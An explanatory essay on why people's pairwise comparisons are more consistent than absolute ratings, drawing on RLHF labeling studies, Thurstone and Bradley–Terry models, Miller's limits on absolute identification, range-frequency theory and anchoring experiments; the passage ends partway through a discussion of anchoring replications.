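# Why relative human judgments are more reliable than absolute ones, and what information they discard

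## What is a relative judgment, and what does it mean to call it reliable?

In a relative judgment, or comparison, a person says which of two or more items has more of some quality. In an absolute judgment, a person considers one item on its own and gives it a label, a grade or a number. Experimental psychologists have long worked with both kinds. Companies that build AI chatbots now collect both in bulk, because they train their chatbots partly on people's judgments of the chatbots' answers. Many researchers in these fields hold that people are more consistent when they compare than when they score, though how far that is true depends partly on what "consistent" means.

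Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. Answer A gives a number of days and explains how to cool the rice safely. Answer B gives the same number of days but no cooling instructions. Two paid labelers rate both answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The first gives A a 6 and B a 5. The second, a harsher marker, gives A a 4 and B a 3. They disagree about every score, but both pick A when asked which answer is better. Their choice of A doesn't show that the first labeler thought both answers were good and the second thought both were mediocre.

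OpenAI collected both relative and absolute judgments when it built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that labelers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt for training data, and in the evaluation they scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7.

A rating is an absolute judgment on a fixed numerical scale. Raters differ in scale use, meaning how severe they are, how widely they spread their scores and how consistent they are. Tsukida and Gupta (2011) point out in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* that one person's 3 may not mean the same as another's, and that it is hard to define how bad an image must look to earn a 1.

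A second distinction is between ordinal and cardinal data. Ordinal data give only an order, while in cardinal data the size of a difference also has meaning, as with temperatures in Celsius, where a rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals a rise from 20 to 30. Ratings correspond only loosely to cardinal data, and comparisons to ordinal data. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that a score of 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully one fifth as good as a 5. Comparisons can also be graded. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models, Lambert describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with no tie in the middle.

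Statisticians explain both absolute and relative judgments by assuming that each item has a latent quality, a number that nobody observes. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) treats a score as an item's latent quality plus random noise. The outcome of a comparison depends on the difference between two items' latent qualities, again with noise.

### Reliability, validity and information

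Reliability is the extent to which repeated judgments agree, whether they come from the same person or from different people. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labelers who produced their training data agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, reports average agreement of about 73 percent for comparisons of summaries, where random answers would produce 50 percent. Agreement ranged from about 65 percent, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs, to about 85 percent. Reliability therefore depends on the items and the judges as much as on the format, and choosing easier pairs can raise it.

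Validity is the extent to which judgments track the quality they are meant to measure. If labelers who know nothing about food safety all preferred a warm, fluent answer that gives a dangerous storage time for rice, their judgments would be perfectly reliable but wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that when the same pool of people both trains and evaluates a system, a good result shows that the system has fitted their judgments, not that those judgments capture "what we really care about". InstructGPT's labelers also had to guess what users wanted, because they had not written most of the prompts. Higher agreement does not identify better judges either. Ouyang and colleagues chose their training labelers with a screening test, but a separate group who had not taken it agreed with one another more often, at 77.3 percent.

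Judgments also differ in how much information they carry. One bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin, and a comparison without ties yields at most one bit, as Shah and colleagues note. A rating from 1 to 7 can yield up to 2.8 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 7), but much of that is noise if the rater scatters scores at random between 4 and 6. Rankings fall in between. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, but these overlap. There are only 362,880 possible orders, so the whole ranking holds at most 18.5 bits, or about 2 bits per answer. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if each were a separate observation, the overlap caused their model to overfit after a single pass through the data.

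A judgment can also be repeatable but carry very little information. Nearly everyone prefers a sensible answer to gibberish, so agreement on that pair approaches 100 percent, and an observer who could predict the winner with 99 percent confidence gains at most about 0.08 of a bit from hearing the result. Whitfill and Slocum describe two cases with more at stake. In one, two answers are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In the other, one answer gives sound health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. People choose almost unanimously in both cases, so the records of their choices look the same.

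### Two models of a noisy comparison

The psychologist Louis Thurstone supplied the first widely used model in 1927. In Thurstone, *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the starting point is that an observer who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days does not always pick the same one. Thurstone inferred that the impression each sample makes must fluctuate. He defined the psychological scale so that the impressions of any one sample form a normal distribution (a bell curve) around its most common value. On each occasion the observer draws one impression of A and one of B, and prefers whichever is higher. Write q(A) and q(B) for the latent qualities, the centers of the two bell curves. Then

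P(A beats B) = Φ( (q(A) − q(B)) / s )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. The variance s² equals s(A)² + s(B)² − 2ρ·s(A)·s(B), in which s(A) and s(B) are the spreads of the separate impressions and ρ is the correlation between them.

Thurstone worked through five versions of the law, with progressively stronger assumptions. The last and simplest, Case V, assumes that every item has the same spread and that the correlation is zero, so s is √2 times the spread of a single item. To estimate a difference in quality, an analyst takes the proportion of people who preferred A, finds the matching point on the normal curve, and multiplies it by √2.

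Case V does not make comparing more reliable than scoring. If raters could report each impression faithfully as a number, subtracting one score from the other would involve the same noise as a direct comparison and would also preserve the size of the difference. Any advantage must therefore come from outside Case V's assumptions. Turning an impression into a number may add error, partly because people can name only a few levels of a stimulus. The two impressions may also rise and fall together, as when a judge in a generous mood thinks better of both samples, which makes ρ positive and reduces s.

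Thurstone designed the law of comparative judgment for one observer making repeated judgments. Applying it to a group in which each person judges once requires a further assumption, which he thought safe as long as prejudices for or against particular features did not split the group. When they do, people disagree partly because their tastes differ, and treating all of that disagreement as error understates how consistent each person is.

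The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(q(B) − q(A)))

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo set out the Bradley–Terry model in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023). Its predictions depend only on the difference between two items' quality scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. The model also assumes that all items lie in one consistent order. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives rock-paper-scissors as the standard case where no set of scores can reproduce the pattern of wins.

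If A's latent value exceeds B's by 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 0.73, so A wins 73 percent of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88 percent, a difference of 3 gives 95 percent, and equal items each win half the time. In Thurstone's Case V, with the spread of a single item as the unit, a difference of 1 gives 76 percent. The two models give different percentages mostly because they use different units. Tsukida and Gupta show that the two curves nearly coincide once they have equal variance, and the choice between them seldom matters in practice.

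A win rate of 73 percent implies less than 73 percent agreement among labelers. If each labeler independently picks A with probability 0.73, two of them will both pick A or both pick B about 61 percent of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). The 73 percent agreement among labelers corresponds to a win rate of about 84 percent and a latent difference of about 1.65, under the simplifying assumption that every pair is equally hard.

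### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement percentages are hard to compare across formats because raters agree by chance much more often on a two-way choice than on a seven-point scale. Researchers therefore use several standardized measures.

Kendall's W measures how closely a panel of judges agrees on the order of a set of items. Each of m judges ranks n items. The analyst adds up each item's ranks and computes S, the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their average. Then W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)). It equals 1 when all the judges give the same ranking and 0 when every item has the same total. Because the formula uses only ranks, a harsh judge and a lenient one can agree perfectly. The meaning of a given W depends on the number of judges; with two, a W of 0.5 means that their rankings are uncorrelated.

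Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement expected by chance: alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative value. Analysts choose how to count disagreement. For ratings they usually use the squared difference between scores, which makes alpha sensitive to how raters use the scale. If one rater gives four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 4, 5, 6 and 7, Kendall's W is 1 but alpha is only 0.22. For two-way comparisons in which each side wins half the time, 73 percent raw agreement gives an alpha of about 0.46. A study's choice of measure can therefore make ratings look much worse than comparisons or hardly worse.

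Split-half correlation measures how reliable pooled results are. The researcher divides the judges at random into two halves, scores every item separately from each half's judgments, and correlates the two sets, usually averaging over many random splits. With ratings, an item's score may be a simple mean; with comparisons, it usually comes from fitting a model such as Bradley-Terry. Since each set of scores uses only half the data, many researchers apply the Spearman-Brown correction, 2r / (1 + r), which turns a correlation of 0.70 into 0.82. The correlation rises with the number of judgments, because individual errors average out. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports, for example, that taking the most common choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. A high split-half correlation may therefore reflect a large number of judgments more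 than a good format.

### Reward models and the first case for comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Developers train it on human judgments and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher rewards, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert reports that almost everyone in the field trains on pairs, each reduced to a chosen and a rejected answer, and keeps ratings on the side. For each pair, the standard training loss is

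loss = −ln σ( r(prompt, chosen answer) − r(prompt, rejected answer) )

where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice. If the chosen answer leads by 1, the loss is 0.31; if the two are level, 0.69; if the chosen answer trails by 1, 1.31. Training changes the network to bring the average down, which pushes the rewards of chosen answers above those of rejected ones. Ouyang and colleagues averaged this loss over all the pairs in each ranking.

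The method owes much of its present form to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human feedback in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched two clips of behavior, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The researchers fitted a reward model to a few hundred or a few thousand of these answers, then used it in place of the human during training. They assumed a 10 percent chance that a person answered at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference between clips is extreme, whereas under the plain Bradley-Terry formula the error rate falls toward zero as the difference grows.

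"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports, from the researchers' experience, that it was "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores". The paper's experiment comparing the two formats used no human ratings. Instead, a program that knew the true reward supplied either comparisons or exact scores. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, and the researchers thought this was probably because rewards varied so widely in scale that a network had trouble predicting them directly. On the Atari games, where they had reduced the rewards to little more than a plus or minus sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. Since the program made no mistakes in either format, the experiment shows how easily a network learns from each kind of label, but the claim about human consistency still needs evidence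 from people.

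## Why can people tell two things apart but fail to name them?

Psychologists study the simplest form of absolute judgment with a task called absolute identification. The experimenter chooses items that differ in only one respect, such as ten tones of different pitch, and numbers them in order. The participant hears one tone at a time, in random order, says its number, and usually then learns the correct number. People do badly at this task, even though it should be easier than rating the quality of an essay, where nobody knows the right score. They make mistakes even when the tones are so far apart that they never confuse two neighbors heard as a pair.

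*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) made this puzzle famous. The experiments Miller reviewed included Pollack's, in which listeners assigned numbers to tones between 100 and 8,000 hertz. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more and many with fourteen. They also could not build up a larger set from smaller ones. A listener may be able to name five high tones in one series and five low tones in another, but will make errors when the experimenter mixes all ten.

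Poor hearing does not explain why people fail to name tones they can tell apart. Murphy, Schneider and Bailey (2010) tested younger and older adults on eight tones of different durations. The two groups were essentially identical at telling neighboring durations apart, but the older adults were better at naming the eight. If the ability to hear differences limited naming, the two groups should have named the tones equally well.

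### The limit in bits

Miller measured performance by the information that passes from the tone to the answer:

information transmitted = uncertainty about the tone before the answer − uncertainty that remains after it

If eight tones are equally likely, identifying which one played takes 3 bits of information, since log₂ 8 = 3. If a listener's answer narrows the possibilities to two equally likely tones, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the answer has transmitted 2 bits. A listener who named four equally likely tones without error would also transmit 2 bits per answer. Raising 2 to the number of bits therefore gives the equivalent number of perfectly named items.

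Pollack asked listeners to name tones from sets of 2 to 14. Perfect naming would have transmitted 1 bit with 2 tones and 3.8 bits with 14. His listeners kept up with that maximum to about 2 bits and then leveled off. Miller put the ceiling at 2.5 bits, while *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) lists the same study at 2.3, which is equivalent to naming about five tones perfectly (2^2.3 ≈ 4.9). The listener's errors are spread over most of the fourteen tones rather than confined to nine of them, and are usually off by a step or two. Together they lose as much information as cutting the set from fourteen tones to five would.

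Stewart and colleagues collected such limits for many kinds of stimulus. The table below gives a selection, with the conversion added.

| What people had to name | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of perfectly named items |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a smell | 1.5 | 3 |
| Saltiness of a solution | 1.7 | 3 |
| Frequency of a tone | 1.6 to 2.3 | 3 to 5 |
| Loudness of a tone | 1.9 to 2.2 | 4 to 5 |
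| Length of a line | 2.4 to 3.0 | 5 to 8 |
| Hue | 3.1 to 3.5 | 9 to 11 |
| Position between two marks on a scale | 3.2 to 3.9 | 9 to 15 |
| Slope of a line | 2.8 to 4.5 | 7 to 23 |

Miller was struck by how narrow the range was across such different senses, but there were exceptions. One experiment on the slope of a line reached 4.5 bits, which corresponds to several times the usual number of items. Participants judging a position between two marks could see both marks as they answered, and those judging a slope could perhaps use the vertical and horizontal in the same way. If so, the highest figures come from tasks that gave participants something to compare the item with.

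A finer answer scale does not raise the limit. In Hake and Garner's experiments on position, some observers could answer with any number from 0 to 100, while others could use only the values that occurred. Both groups transmitted about 3.25 bits. Miller noted that psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales on the hunch that finer categories add little, and he thought Pollack's results supported this hunch, at least for pitch.

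A comparison yields at most 1 bit of information, and the name of a tone can carry more than twice that. But naming loses resolution. When people name tones by number, they often give the same number to two tones that nobody would mix up side by side, or number them in the wrong order.

### Three regularities

Stewart and colleagues identified three patterns that any explanation has to fit. The first is that spreading the items further apart hardly raises the ceiling. In one of their experiments, 120 students named sets of six, eight or ten tones. With neighboring tones 6 percent apart in frequency, the students transmitted 1.26 bits whatever the size of the set. With tones 12 percent apart, they transmitted between 1.39 and 1.52 bits. A later experiment used ten tones 25 percent apart, and students transmitted 1.41 bits, the same as for ten tones at 12 percent. Roughly quadrupling the spacing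 therefore raised performance on ten tones from the equivalent of 2.4 perfectly named tones to 2.7. Wider spacing does help when the items are so close together that people confuse them even in pairs, but the gains soon level off.

People also name the items at the ends of the range more accurately than those in the middle. This is partly because a listener can mistake the lowest tone only for a higher one, but can mistake a middle tone for either a higher or a lower one. However, accuracy declines gradually toward the middle, and the gap between the ends and the middle widens as the set grows. In an experiment by Lacouture and Marley, people distinguished two middle items almost perfectly when those two made up the whole set, but did much worse on the same two items in a larger set.

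The third pattern is that answers drift toward the item that came just before. After a loud tone, people tend to overestimate a softer one, and the bigger the gap between the two, the bigger the error. Items from two or more trials back push answers away from themselves, though more weakly. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment that had failed to find strong sequence effects, except where people made no errors. Ratings outside the laboratory also shift with context, as the next section describes.

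### The relative judgment model

Stewart and colleagues proposed a relative judgment model, in which the listener hears how far the new tone is from the last one and adds that distance to the number the experimenter has just announced for the last one. For example, if the last tone was number 4 and the new one sounds three steps higher, the listener answers 7 (Stewart, 2007, *Absolute Identification Is Relative*). In this model, people do the task without remembering how loud, long or high any numbered item is.

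The model starts from the difference between the two tones. Write X(n) for the physical size of the item on trial n, such as its frequency, and A for a constant that depends on the sense involved. The perceived difference is

D(n) = A · ln( X(n) / X(n−1) )

The logarithm means that equal ratios sound like equal steps. Traces of earlier differences then leak into the current one:

D*(n) = D(n) + α₁·D(n−1) + α₂·D(n−2) + …

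The weights α lie between 0 and 1 and shrink with age, so that the most recent difference leaks in most. Finally, the listener converts the result into a number:

R(n) = F(n−1) + D*(n)/λ + ρZ

R(n) is the answer before rounding to a label, and F(n−1) is the correct number for the previous item. The constant λ is the difference that the listener treats as one step. Z is random noise with a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, σ. The multiplier ρ is the number of labels that are still possible. If the previous tone was number 4 in a set of ten and the new one sounds higher, the answer must be from 5 to 10, so ρ is 6. If the two tones sound the same, ρ is 1.

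The noise term produces the ceiling. When Stewart and colleagues fitted the model to the 120 students' answers, using the same settings for all three set sizes, σ was about 0.22. If tone 8 follows tone 4, six labels remain and the noise has a standard deviation of 6 × 0.22, or 1.3 steps. Ignoring leakage, R(n) falls within half a step of 8 only about 30 percent of the time. If tone 8 follows tone 6, only four labels remain and the figure rises to about 44 percent. With two tones in the set, one label remains and errors almost vanish, which is why people can name the tones in a pair.

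If the experimenter doubles the number of tones, the listener has about twice as many candidate labels for each tone, so errors span about twice as many steps and the extra labels add almost no information. Spreading the tones out doesn't help either, because the perceived differences and the difference that counts as one step grow in proportion, leaving their ratio, D*/λ, unchanged. The limit comes from turning a difference into a number, so hearing the difference more clearly doesn't remove it.

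The same equations produce better performance at the ends. Averaged over every possible previous tone in a set of ten, 4.6 labels are in the running when tone 1 plays and 6.6 when tone 5 plays, so the middle tone suffers more noise. To see the effects of order, write S(n) for the true number of the item on trial n, and assume that the tones are evenly spaced and the listener has the step size right. The average answer then works out as

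S(n) + α₁·S(n−1) − (α₁ − α₂)·S(n−2) − …

Because S(n−1) is added and S(n−2) is subtracted, the answer shifts toward the previous item and away from the one before that. Suppose a session opens with tones 2, 9 and 5. The fit to the 120 students' answers gave an α₁ of 0.11, so the seven-step jump left over from tones 2 and 9 adds about 0.8 to the answer for tone 5.

In Thurstone's simplest model, comparisons have no advantage if people can report each impression faithfully as a number (see Section 1). The relative judgment model offers one explanation of why they can't. Under this model, people judge by comparing, and converting a comparison into a number adds noise.

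### Evidence for the model

People almost never mistake the direction of a change. In the 120-student experiment, only 1.2 percent of answers put the new tone on the wrong side of the previous one. When the same tone came up twice in a row in the ten-tone sets, people named it correctly more than 98 percent of the time.

Stewart and Chater had earlier used eight levels of loudness, each played as either a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed, the previous sound had less influence on the answer, and accuracy fell. This is what one would expect if people name a sound by comparing it with the last one and find a hiss hard to compare with a tone. If the previous sound only biased an otherwise accurate absolute judgment, accuracy should have improved.

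Stewart and colleagues also lied to their participants on 5 percent of trials, announcing a number one step too high or too low. The model implies that the next answer should be off by the same amount, since the listener adds the new difference to a false starting point. Answers shifted in the direction of the lie by an average of 0.57 of a step. A listener with a stored scale might also shift, by relabeling the whole scale after an apparent mistake. But that listener should have no reason to relabel when the lie confirms a wrong answer, and the shift appeared in those cases too. The shift was little more than half the predicted size, which suggests that people also draw on something other than the last item.

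### Models with stored magnitudes

Most other models assume that people do remember absolute magnitudes. In models based on Thurstone's work, the listener keeps fixed boundaries that divide the range of impressions into numbered categories. Adding tones to a fixed range crowds the boundaries together, which explains part of the ceiling, but spreading the tones out should then solve the problem. Durlach and Braida dealt with this by adding memory noise that grows in proportion to the range. Stewart and colleagues object that Durlach and Braida gave no psychological reason for it. Exemplar models, in which people store a memory of each item with its label and look for the best match, need a similar assumption. In other models, people store only the two ends of the range and place each item between them, which readily explains why they do best near the ends.

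Ward and Lockhead found direct evidence that some memory of magnitude lasts. When they changed the loudness of the whole set of sounds from one day to the next, people's judgments leaned toward the previous day's numbering. Stewart and colleagues accept that "long-term representations" of magnitude may exist, but hold that they are too poor to support naming or that people for some reason don't use them.

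The sharpest early criticism of the relative judgment model came from Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*. With its published settings, the model predicts poor accuracy when a very small item follows a very large one or the reverse, because almost every label is then possible. In data on line lengths, accuracy after such jumps was high. Brown and colleagues found settings that fitted this result better, but those settings worsened the fit elsewhere. Stewart replied with three more data sets and confirmed the pattern in all of them. When he refitted the original model to each person's individual answers, it predicted a rise in accuracy after the largest jumps, but the predicted rise was too small.

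Stewart then let the model compare an item with the one two trials back when that one was much closer than the previous item. If tones 9, 1 and 10 come up, the listener judges 10 against 9 rather than 1. This improved the fit but moved the model somewhat away from the original idea. He acknowledged that a model that could use any earlier item for comparison would in effect be an exemplar model, and that relative and absolute models could be seen as two ends of a continuum.

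A second dispute concerned uneven spacing. If tones 1 and 2 are far apart while 2 and 3 are close, no single step size converts differences into labels, and Brown and colleagues argued in 2009 that purely relative models therefore fail. Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, answered that a listener could learn a table of rules such as "after a 2, a small rise means 3 and a large drop means 1". The table contains only differences and labels, and their version of the model fitted the data about as well as its main competitor. But the table is itself long-term knowledge of how the tones are spaced, so the model now relies on lasting memory, though it still doesn't need a direct link from a sound to a number.

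That competitor, a model called SAMBA, stores the ends of the range in memory. According to Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, it covers the widest set of findings, including response times, which the relative judgment model makes no predictions about. It can also reproduce the effect of false feedback. To match people's accuracy on repeated items, however, its designers had to let the previous item replace one of the ends on 62.5 percent of trials.

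Guest and colleagues tested the relative account more directly. They showed 16 students eight lines, each 16 percent longer than the last, one at a time and in random order. The students had to say how many steps, from 0 to 7, separated each line from the one before. When the same line appeared twice in a row, only 35 percent of answers were correct, where guessing would give 12.5 percent, and on the larger jumps the students did no better than chance. The researchers then worked out which line each answer would have implied in a naming task. These implied names were far less accurate than those of a separate group who had simply named the lines, and they were no more accurate at the ends of the range than in the middle. If people name lines by first working out the jump, it is hard to see why they should be so bad at reporting it.

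The result is evidence against the relative judgment model as an account of naming. Guest and colleagues caution, though, that people might not be able to consciously report the comparison the model describes, and that their students learned afterwards only the size of each jump, not the line's position in the set. The result is much weaker evidence against comparisons in general, because the students had to put one of eight numbers on the difference between two lines, not say which was longer. Choosing that number is itself a hard absolute judgment. Whether people can say how much two things differ is discussed later.

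In *Memory of relative magnitude judgments informs absolute identification*, Chandrasekaran, Srinivasan and Srivastava try to combine the two views. They point out that each family of models tends to explain easily what the other struggles with. In their model, people compare each item with the previous one, remember the outcomes, and use a sample of those memories to choose a label.

The theories differ on whether people judge an item against the previous item, the ends of the range or a remembered example. In all of them, people naming a single item have to supply the reference from memory, whereas people comparing two items side by side can see or hear both. The case for comparisons therefore doesn't depend on the relative judgment model being right.

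### What practice changes

For decades, researchers believed that training could barely raise the limit on how many stimuli people can name. In a 1977 study, people naming six stimuli improved by only 8.5 percent over 12,000 trials, even though they earned money for doing well. Rouder and colleagues found evidence against this view in 2004, when they trained people to name lines of different lengths. Within four sessions, one participant could name 20 lines almost perfectly, which comes to more than 4 bits of information. But they tested only three people, two of whom were researchers on the study.

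Dodds, Donkin and colleagues (2009), in *Revising the limits of learning in Absolute Identification*, repeated the work with newcomers, who practiced on 30 lines for ten sessions. One group gained 0.84 bits and another 0.76. Because participants might have been measuring the lines against the edges of the screen, the researchers reran the task in a dark room, with the monitor's edges covered and pairs of dots in place of lines. The gain was still 0.55 bits. These gains are equivalent to naming 46 to 79 percent more items perfectly, and performance was still rising when practice ended. *Increasing Capacity*, a follow-up by the same group, found that the improvement also occurs in more typical versions of the task and is not limited to a few exceptional people.

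Practice improves some judgments more than others. Dodds and colleagues found that people learned to identify line lengths faster than loudness, and that with only 16 items progress soon stopped. They also recount that Robert Nosofsky, a leading researcher in the field, practiced on tones in a soundproof booth for days and hardly improved. It is also unclear what the successful learners had learned. In *Multidimensional scaling methods for absolute identification data* (2010), the same group raised the possibility that lines which differ only in length on the screen differ in two or more ways in people's minds.

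Miller's ceiling therefore applies to people with ordinary amounts of practice, and thousands of trials can raise it for some materials. In nearly all of these experiments, though, participants learned the correct label after an error. Labelers who score chatbot answers can't get this feedback, because there is no agreed true score.

### More than one dimension

Miller noted that people can identify far more than seven faces or words; they recognize hundreds of faces and thousands of words without trouble. A musician with absolute pitch can also name 50 or 60 tones, which Miller admitted he couldn't explain. Faces and words differ from one another in many ways at once. In experiments where stimuli varied in more than one dimension, the limit rose, but it stayed below the sum of the limits for each dimension. People transmitted 3.25 bits about a point on a line and 4.6 bits about a dot in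 a square, where two independent judgments would have given 6.5. For tones that varied in both pitch and loudness, they transmitted 3.1 bits out of a possible 4.8.

In the most ambitious of these experiments, Pollack and Ficks varied tones in six ways, including pitch, loudness and rhythm of interruption, with five levels of each. Listeners rated every feature separately. Together the ratings transmitted 7.2 bits, enough to identify about 150 kinds of sound without error. That is only 1.2 bits per feature, less than people achieve when pitch or loudness varies alone. Miller concluded that people can make fairly crude judgments of several things at once. He listed three main ways around the limit, including adding dimensions and making relative judgments instead of absolute ones.

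Essays and chatbot answers are more like faces than tones because they vary in many ways at once. Two answers about storing cooked rice can differ in accuracy, completeness, length and tone, so a reader has many cues for placing each of them. The experiments on single dimensions therefore give no reason to think that a labeler can distinguish only five grades of answer. They are more relevant when a company asks for one overall score, because the labeler must then combine several impressions into a single rating. But Miller's experiments did not test that step, since his listeners in the six-feature experiment reported each feature separately. Comparing two answers can also be hard in a way that comparing the pitch of two tones is not. One answer may be more accurate and the other clearer, and the labeler has to decide which matters more.

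## What moves the number a person gives?

After forming an overall impression of an answer, a labeler still has to decide whether to give it a 4 or a 5. That decision depends on the answer, but also on the other answers in the batch, numbers the labeler happens to have seen, and personal habit.

### The rest of the set

In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory to explain why people rate the same item differently when it appears among different items. Under the theory, people compromise between two ways of using a scale. They place each item according to how far it lies between the worst and best items in the set, but they also try to use every part of the scale about equally often, which amounts to rating by rank. The formula is

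J = w · (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min) + (1 − w) · (rank − 1) / (N − 1)

S is how good the item seems, S_min and S_max are the values of S for the worst and best items, N is the number of items, and the rank counts up from the worst. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. J runs from 0 to 1, so the rating on a seven-point scale is 1 + 6J.

Suppose a labeler rates two sets of five chatbot answers and gives range and rank equal weight (w = 0.5). Each set contains an answer whose quality is 60 out of 100.

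| Quality of the five answers | Place of the 60 in the range | Place of the 60 in the ranking | J | Rating of the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, 60, 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 4.75 |
| 20, 60, 80, 90, 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 3.25 |

With ratings rounded to whole numbers, the same answer gets a 5 in one set and a 3 in the other, even though the lowest and highest quality are the same in both sets. If the worst answer in the second set had a quality of 50 instead of 20, the rating would fall further, to 2.35.

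Within either set, the labeler still puts the answers in the right order, because both parts of the formula rise with quality. But pooling the sets can lose this order. The answer of quality 40 in the first set gets 3.25, the same rating as the answer of quality 60 in the second. The gaps between ratings aren't comparable across sets either. A gap of 2.25 points separates qualities of 60 and 100 in the first set, but 80 and 100 in the second.

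People shift their ratings in this way even when they rate how large printed numerals are, so misperception can hardly be the cause. The range effect is also well known to engineers who test synthetic voices, usually by asking listeners to rate recordings from 1 to 5 and averaging the ratings. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) describes how listeners tend to use the whole scale whatever the range of quality in the test. A mediocre voice can therefore score much better among poor voices than among excellent ones. Some organizers include recordings of real speech, which fixes the top of the scale, but the other voices still determine what a 2 or a 3 means.

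Researchers disagree more about the effect of rank. Putnam-Farr and Morewedge did not detect one in their 2021 studies of salary satisfaction. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* argues that those studies were not designed to give a powerful test, and cites many experiments that found rank effects in related judgments.

### Arbitrary numbers

A number outside the set can also pull a judgment toward it. In the best-known demonstration, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65 (*Anchoring and Adjustment*). The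 number acted as an anchor even though people could see that it came from a spin of the wheel.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested whether an arbitrary number also changes what people will pay. They showed 55 business students at MIT six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Students knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase, so they had a reason to be honest.

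Students whose two digits were higher tended to offer more. The correlation between the digits and the offers ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, depending on the product. The table shows the average offers for four of the six products, with students grouped by their digits.

| Students' last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
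| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

The order of similar goods hardly changed. More than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. But students in the highest fifth offered more for the trackball than students in the lowest fifth offered for the keyboard, so comparing prices across the two groups would put the products in the wrong order.

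Ariely and his colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. They suggested that people begin with only a rough range of acceptable prices. For example, a student might accept any price from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. If her digits are 25 and she happens to agree to buy the average wine for $25, she then has to price the rare wine above $25 to be consistent. Her prices are coherent because they reflect which wine she values more, but arbitrary because they depend on a first answer that could have been no.

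The experiment is weaker evidence for comparisons than it may seem. The students never compared two products; the researchers inferred the order from their prices. The researchers also reported a stable order only within a category, where one product was plainly better than the other. Across categories, the trackball and the average wine change places from one fifth of the students to another, although each fifth had only about eleven students, so chance alone could explain it. Each student also had a single anchor for all six products, which would push all of that student's prices in the same direction and preserve their order. A different anchor for each product could change that order.

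### How well anchoring replicates

The effect of anchors on factual estimates has replicated well. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) note in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* that a project covering 36 samples found stronger effects than the original study. The evidence on prices is much more mixed.

*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) repeated the shopping experiment with students in a laboratory, using a spreadsheet to give each student a random number. The correlations between that number and the prices students named ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 among 79 students who named selling prices, and were all close to zero among 78 others who named buying prices. The researchers found no anchoring when students priced lotteries.

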